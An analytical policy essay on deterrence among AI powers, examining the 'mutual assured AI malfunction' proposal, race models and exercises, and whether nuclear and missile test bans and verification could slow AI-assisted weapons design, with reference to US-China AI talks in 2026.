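Some writers want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, perhaps none will try. The three writers call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI when the paper was published.

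The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM requires a state to attack during peacetime to stop a rival's research, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to act only if it is attacked. MAIM also relies on the victim to accept the damage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect MAIM to be stable on its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists three requirements for stability: clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM will become the default as governments recognise the danger.

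Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States ahead of China in AI. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to end its status as a great power or topple its government. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. This is only a rough guide, since the result would be 15 percent if each figure were ten points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

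RAND researchers have assessed the proposal, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Delaney collects objections from people at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and his own institute, along with possible answers. The main disagreements are about red lines, hidden progress, dispersed computing and escalation.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the forbidden act, such as a missile launch, is obvious. AI development has no equivalent, because a country can add computing power in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat as basic conditions for deterrence, and finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stability.

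Defenders reply that ambiguity can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A state could also show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage. This answer is reasonable for an open race towards superintelligence but less convincing for a slow build-up, because the saboteur still has to choose when to act and may keep delaying.

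A state can't respond to an advance it has not noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Pruet and colleagues point out that an advance made in a small data centre may be practically invisible from outside. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, needed no large facility to discover a form of encryption, which they kept secret for years before anyone described it publicly.

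Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because its spies are capable and American companies probably can't keep them out. He also thinks superintelligence would probably take months or years to emerge from earlier systems, which would give China time to react. But he accepts that it is far easier for spies to report what a model does now than for anyone to predict how it will affect the balance of power.

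False alarms are another problem. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service flags 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. Only about 30 percent of its alarms would be right, so a state that sabotaged every flagged project would mostly attack harmless ones.

The leading state could try to protect its AI from attack by moving it underground or training it across many sites. Delaney answers that computing is very centralised today, and that protecting it would take time and money, which might let the rival catch up. Even without destroying any data centres, an attacker could plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the owner might then hesitate to use the model in its armed forces.

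Fear of escalation could deter an attack. China might expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, and the victim might think the attack was aimed at its economy or armed forces. Defenders reply that a state would begin with cyberattacks or covert sabotage and leave time to negotiate. One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to threaten either country with.

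Covert sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. If the victim thinks the sabotage was an accident or blames someone else, it won't know that it has crossed a line. If the attacker makes its responsibility clear, the victim will find it harder not to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. The argument is strong if leaders come to expect an abrupt and permanent shift in power. If they do not, encouraging them to plan sabotage could create a new danger.

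### What do the models and exercises add?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) studies why countries race. In its model, two identical countries each choose either normal development or a faster kind that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as accidents, misuse and conflict. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is below one half.

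Both countries will accelerate, although both would be better off holding back, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows the expected result for each country at a low and a high value of *c*.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
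| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

If a country must give up 10 points to accelerate, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 points instead of 60. If it must give up 25, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will if it expects the other to. Trustworthy information about what the rival is doing can therefore prevent a race in the second case but not in the first.

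Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Holding back is easier while AGI seems distant, because the countries care more about the steady benefits they collect in the meantime. In the low-cost example, holding back must bring at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if the chance of AGI is 10 percent, and at least 6 more if it is 50 percent. Agreements would therefore become harder to keep as AGI became more likely, which is when leaders would most want them.

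The model does not include attacks, but adding an expected loss from sabotage for any country that accelerates shows what MAIM might do. If the shared cost is 10, an expected loss of more than 6 would stop either country from accelerating first, because it would end up with less than the 60 it already has. Stopping a race in which both were already accelerating would take an expected loss of more than 16. Sabotage would therefore work better as an early threat than as a later remedy. This assumes that sabotage never hits a country that held back and never causes a war.

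In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models both sabotage and preemptive strikes. In his basic model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding superweapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing risks that threaten both countries, such as loss of control over AI.

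Repeated play can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but makes competition worse in Root's. The two models allow different actions and assign different payoffs, so neither can show how real governments would behave. They are more useful for identifying which beliefs matter, such as how much the first country to reach AGI would gain, how much danger both countries share, and how soon AGI might arrive.

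Researchers can use exercises, in which people stand in for governments, instead of assuming how governments will act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, describes a series of exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

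This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about speed and first-mover advantage drive the risk. It is weak evidence about war, because an aggressive response need not mean an attack and the participants did not face real consequences. Bypassing procedures is still worrying, because those procedures give sceptics a chance to question a bad forecast. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

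### Restraint or resilience

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers who assessed MAIM, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the great powers should rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Each side would limit how far it pushes its advantage and persuade the other that it is safe, while resilience would limit the damage if restraint or assurance failed.

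A state's assurances to its rivals are hard to trust because it can break them after winning the race, which is known as the commitment problem. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI models against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would accept such a limit. Talks could still correct mistaken fears. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

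Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a plan that depends less on trust. The United States would make its data centres and other AI infrastructure harder to disable, and would develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The plan borrows from measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. If the United States could survive a period in which China had better AI, it would have less reason to attack China's data centres, and China would gain less by attacking America's.

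Making data centres more resilient conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to see and sabotage each other's projects. For this reason, Delaney says that people who favour MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak protection also makes models easier to steal and data centres easier for terrorists or criminals to attack. Resilience avoids these problems, although a rival might see new underground data centres as preparation for a race and attack before they were finished.

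A trailing state might prefer to steal its rival's AI rather than attack. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. A state that expects to have time to copy the AI during that process has less reason to attack.

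### If the target is a weapons laboratory

This debate is mostly about general AI. Attacking a weapons laboratory that used AI to work faster would be more dangerous, and states would usually be less tempted to do it. Los Alamos and Livermore are central to the American nuclear arsenal, so an attack on either could look like the start of an attempt to disarm the United States. An attack on a commercial data centre would be serious, but it would be less likely to be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war.

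The attacker would also gain less time. In the hypothetical ten-year programme, making design ten times faster saves 2.7 years. Destroying the laboratory's AI would therefore delay the programme by at most 2.7 years, unless the attack also destroyed test equipment or factories, or killed irreplaceable staff. The laboratory could probably keep copies of its models and data elsewhere, and the supplier of a commercial model would still have the original.

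A rival would also struggle to tell how much AI had sped up weapons development. It could see a new supercomputer building, but not whether the engineers inside were working two or ten times as fast. American officials cannot yet separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing in their own test vehicle. A foreign intelligence service would have less information, and its government would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war based on that service's estimate.

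Each advance is also likely to be smaller. A state that expects one new weapon to cut its share of the disputed benefits from 50 to 40 percent should accept only about a 1 percent risk of war to delay it by a year. If three more weapons each took another ten points, its share would fall to 10 percent, but a state that considered them one at a time would never accept even a 5 percent risk. If it lost the same 40 points at once, it would accept a 17 percent risk. A state that foresaw the whole series might act earlier, but it would need a long and reliable forecast.

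Research that threatened a state's second-strike capability would be an exception, because one success might put that state's survival in doubt. The threatened state could still move its submarines, build decoys or add warheads while its deterrent worked, all of which would be safer than bombing a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos. If it did act against a laboratory, it would most likely choose a cyberattack that corrupted data or slowed the computers. That might not lead to war, but the victim could hardly be sure that the intruder had not also tampered with its nuclear weapons.

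## Could test bans slow AI-assisted weapons design?

Rivals who fear each other's weapons research could agree to limit it. Governments have often tried this, usually by restricting tests. Engineers can design a weapon in an ordinary office, but seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, and radars can track a missile in flight. Armed forces also rarely trust a weapon that nobody has tested, so limiting tests indirectly limits design. AI doesn't make tests harder to detect, but it might let engineers do without some of them.

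### What earlier treaties achieved

| Agreement | What it restricts | How states check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Their own sensors | Testing moved underground |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground explosions above 150 kilotons | Seismographs, plus visits to test sites from 1990 | The largest tests ended, but development continued |
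| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network, with inspections only once in force | Not in force, though most states observe it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Flight tests of more than one new type of land-based intercontinental missile | Satellites, radars and missiles' radio signals | Never in force, but largely observed until 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Development, testing and deployment of some missile defences | Satellites and radars | Lasted until the United States left in 2002 |
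| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No inspections | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |

In the talks that led to the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three. They settled for banning the kinds of test that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons design. The United States conducted 1,054 explosive tests in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), and about two-thirds of them came after the treaty.

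The 1974 treaty's limit of 150 kilotons was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments over Soviet cheating held the treaty up in the US Senate. Part of the problem was that seismic estimates of yield depend on the rock at the test site. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in yield raises seismic magnitude by about 0.75. If the rock makes the magnitude 0.3 higher than analysts expect for a given yield, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 375. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty entered into force two years later.

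Calculation was already replacing some tests in the 1970s, when weapons designers adapted to the 150-kiloton limit by testing larger warheads at reduced yield and calculating how they would perform at full yield.

The 1996 treaty has a more ambitious aim, described in its preamble as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. It still lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India refused to sign, partly because the treaty left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons on computers, an objection that AI strengthens.

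Whether states agree to limit missile tests depends heavily on who has already tested. At arms talks in 1970, the United States proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles that would have included tests and required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests. The Americans had been testing such missiles since 1968 and the Soviets had not begun, so each proposal suited the side that made it, and neither succeeded.

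SALT II let each side flight-test one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, for example, its length or launch weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 percent. They also agreed not to encrypt the radio signals missiles send back during tests if this would make it harder to check compliance. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tested what it called an upgrade of an old missile. The United States called it a second new type, and Soviet encryption made the dispute harder to settle.

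### What counts as development?

In the ABM Treaty, the two superpowers agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For "develop", the Russian text used a verb that means "create". Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. Under his reading, the ban in effect began when the other side could start to observe the work.

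In 1985, the Reagan administration argued that this ban did not cover defences based on new physical principles, such as lasers, so the United States could develop and test these in space as long as it didn't deploy them. Many senators objected that they had approved a stricter treaty. Congress withheld money for tests that only the new reading would have allowed, and the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993. A treaty that banned "AI-assisted development" without defining it would probably lead to worse disputes.

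The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable dividing line, because it allows states to work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes. The same laboratory work can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its aim. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was 1992 before President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

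### Can simulation replace tests of new designs?

Under stockpile stewardship, American laboratories have maintained their warheads without nuclear test explosions since 1992. They combine simulations with old test records and experiments on components. Some of these experiments, held underground in Nevada, blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress and successive administrations have periodically debated whether these methods provide enough confidence in the warheads.

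The programme shows that simulation can replace explosive tests for known designs. AI might extend this to new designs that stay close to tested ones. NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, says its new W93 submarine warhead won't need an explosive test because it draws on designs the United States has already tested. AI could search the possibilities between tested designs much more thoroughly than people can.

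A government may also accept some uncertainty about whether its bomb will work. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested one, and South Africa built six bombs without an explosive test. A test ban therefore does little to stop a state from getting a simple bomb, though it does more to stop it from developing an advanced one.

Unfamiliar designs are riskier. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. An AI trained on earlier tests could easily have made the same mistake. Modern simulations use far better physics, but their users still can't be sure they have left nothing out.

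The Reliable Replacement Warhead suggests that even a modestly new design raises doubts about whether it will work. Its designers meant to avoid explosive tests by staying within past experience. In 2007 JASON, a panel of independent scientists who advise the US government, found that the laboratories had not yet shown that they could certify the warhead without such tests. Congress then stopped funding it, partly for other reasons, so nobody knows whether the laboratories would have succeeded.

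Weapons laboratories could measure how much AI helps them predict the performance of designs unlike those they have already tested. They could withhold the results of some old tests, including the most unusual ones, from an AI-assisted simulation and compare its predictions with the real results. No laboratory has published such a trial, and one that did would reveal a great deal to its rivals.

### Would a limit on tests bind harder?

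The hypothetical ten-year programme, with three years of design, four of testing and three of production, shows how AI and a test limit would interact. Suppose the weapon is a missile that needs 20 test flights, and its developers normally manage five a year, but a treaty then allows only two a year.

| | Flights needed | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 10 years | 16 years |
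| AI makes design 10 times faster | 20 | 7.3 years | 13.3 years |
| AI also replaces 12 flights | 8 | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |

The limit adds six years to the programme with or without faster design. This lengthens the ordinary programme by 60 percent and the one with faster design by 82 percent, because testing takes up most of the time once design is faster. If AI also replaces 12 of the flights, the limit adds only 2.4 years. A treaty would therefore delay weapons development much less if AI reduced the need for flights than if it only sped up design.

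Fewer tests also mean less certainty. If a missile has succeeded in all *n* of its test flights, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a missile has flown successfully 20 times without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After only eight successful flights, it could be as high as 31 percent. A state with 100 missiles that fail 31 percent of the time could still retaliate with about 69, but it could hardly plan to destroy 100 enemy weapons at once. Limits on tests can therefore improve strategic stability, because doubt about reliability discourages a first strike more than it weakens retaliation. The benefit shrinks if leaders trust simulations too much. A nervous state might also build extra missiles in case some fail.

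A test ban favours states that have already run many tests. China has announced only 45 nuclear tests, so it has far fewer results than the United States for training an AI or checking a simulation. Losey (2025) reported in Defense News that specialists agreed other countries would resume full tests if the United States did, and could then catch up on nuclear knowledge. If AI makes old test data more valuable, the United States gains even more from the ban, and states with little data have more reason to break it.

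### Nuclear testing in 2026

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought the order meant explosive tests, and others thought it meant missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the tests then planned would not be nuclear explosions. A year after the order, the government had not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

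New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed new types of missile but provided for the two countries to exchange data from some test flights.

The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reported that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, a few percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. He said China hid its tests by "decoupling", or muffling the shock by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China called the claims "outright lies".

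The public evidence for the alleged Chinese test is thin. American officials later pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, said the signal was consistent with an explosion but could have been natural, because it was weak and only one station had recorded it. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's sensors, said the sensors had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone could not establish the cause.

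The treaty does not define an explosion. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions, while the United States reads it as permitting none. This disagreement could matter more if AI lets designers learn more from each experiment, because they may then gain useful knowledge from tests too small for outsiders to detect.

The United States is trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognise low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment to the accusations against China. The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had also been talking quietly about China's arsenal and the suspected tests (cited in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China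 On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration's text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions neither nuclear tests nor AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused three-way talks on arms reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

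### What have the US–China talks on AI covered?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced AI models before release and on keeping people in command of them (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A model could pass all of these tests and still help to design missiles.

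After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement concerns the use of weapons, so it would leave laboratories free to develop them as fast as they can. Bessent also described no way of checking compliance.

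The planned US-China channel for AI incidents could be somewhat useful to weapons laboratories. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle cases such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. If an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese weapons laboratory's computers, a quick call might keep China from mistaking the breach for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, noted that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents. The experts did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules for AI.

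The United States is still trying to slow China's AI development without China's consent. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These controls don't require inspectors in China, but China has a strong incentive to evade them.

### Why inspection may reveal too much

A treaty could in theory limit AI-assisted design directly, with inspectors to check which software a laboratory uses and for what. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom accept such terms. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may help its rival to attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of openness allows inspectors to verify compliance without making the state too vulnerable. They argue that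 this trade-off undermined arms control in the Cold War, between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991.

Faster development makes the conflict worse. To have a 90 percent chance of discovering a hidden ten-year programme before it ends, inspectors need about a 21 percent chance of finding it each year. They need about 37 percent for a five-year programme and 68 percent for a two-year one. They would therefore have to visit more places or see more at each one, at a time when the inspected state had more to hide.

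Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy and armed forces. They reject an AI version of the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors checking an advanced AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it, which at a weapons laboratory would be among the country's most sensitive secrets.

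Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. A small "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for AI in weapons, such as digital watermarks, separate hardware or decisions that auditors can follow. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space launchers and long-range missiles in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept missiles in underground silos and launched satellites from pads above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart. The two governments did this for military reasons, but it also helped arms control.

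Companies might well join such a cartel. When governments agreed to ban chemical weapons, the American chemical industry had reason to take part because it could lose up to $600 million a year if it was shut out of regulated markets. Weapons laboratories now buy AI from commercial suppliers, and governments could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the standards.

The proposal suits AI inside a drone or missile better than AI used to design weapons. A watermark could show a rival that a laboratory's model is military, which the rival already assumes, but not whether engineers are using it to improve a decoy or a first-strike weapon. A state laboratory could also run an open-weight model without the watermark. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if a state that cheated could neither keep a secret lead for long nor gain much from it. The states most worried about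 AI-accelerated weapons fear that neither condition will hold.

### Limits that rivals could check

Test limits avoid much of this difficulty because rivals can check them from outside. A modern version of SALT II could cap how many times a year each state flight-tests new long-range missiles, and require notice of every launch. The states could share data from a few of those tests, as New START provided for. The data would reveal something about a missile's performance, but much less than a visit to the laboratory that designed it.

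Politics currently work against limits on testing. The United States is opening more test ranges because it wants its developers to test sooner and more often. China would probably reject a cap that preserved an American lead in tested weapons, and Washington would be reluctant to let China conduct extra tests to catch up. The two sides could still start by notifying each other of launches, which would not restrict testing and would require little of either side.

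Even a well-designed cap would miss better submarine-hunting software, which a navy can test on recordings it already has.
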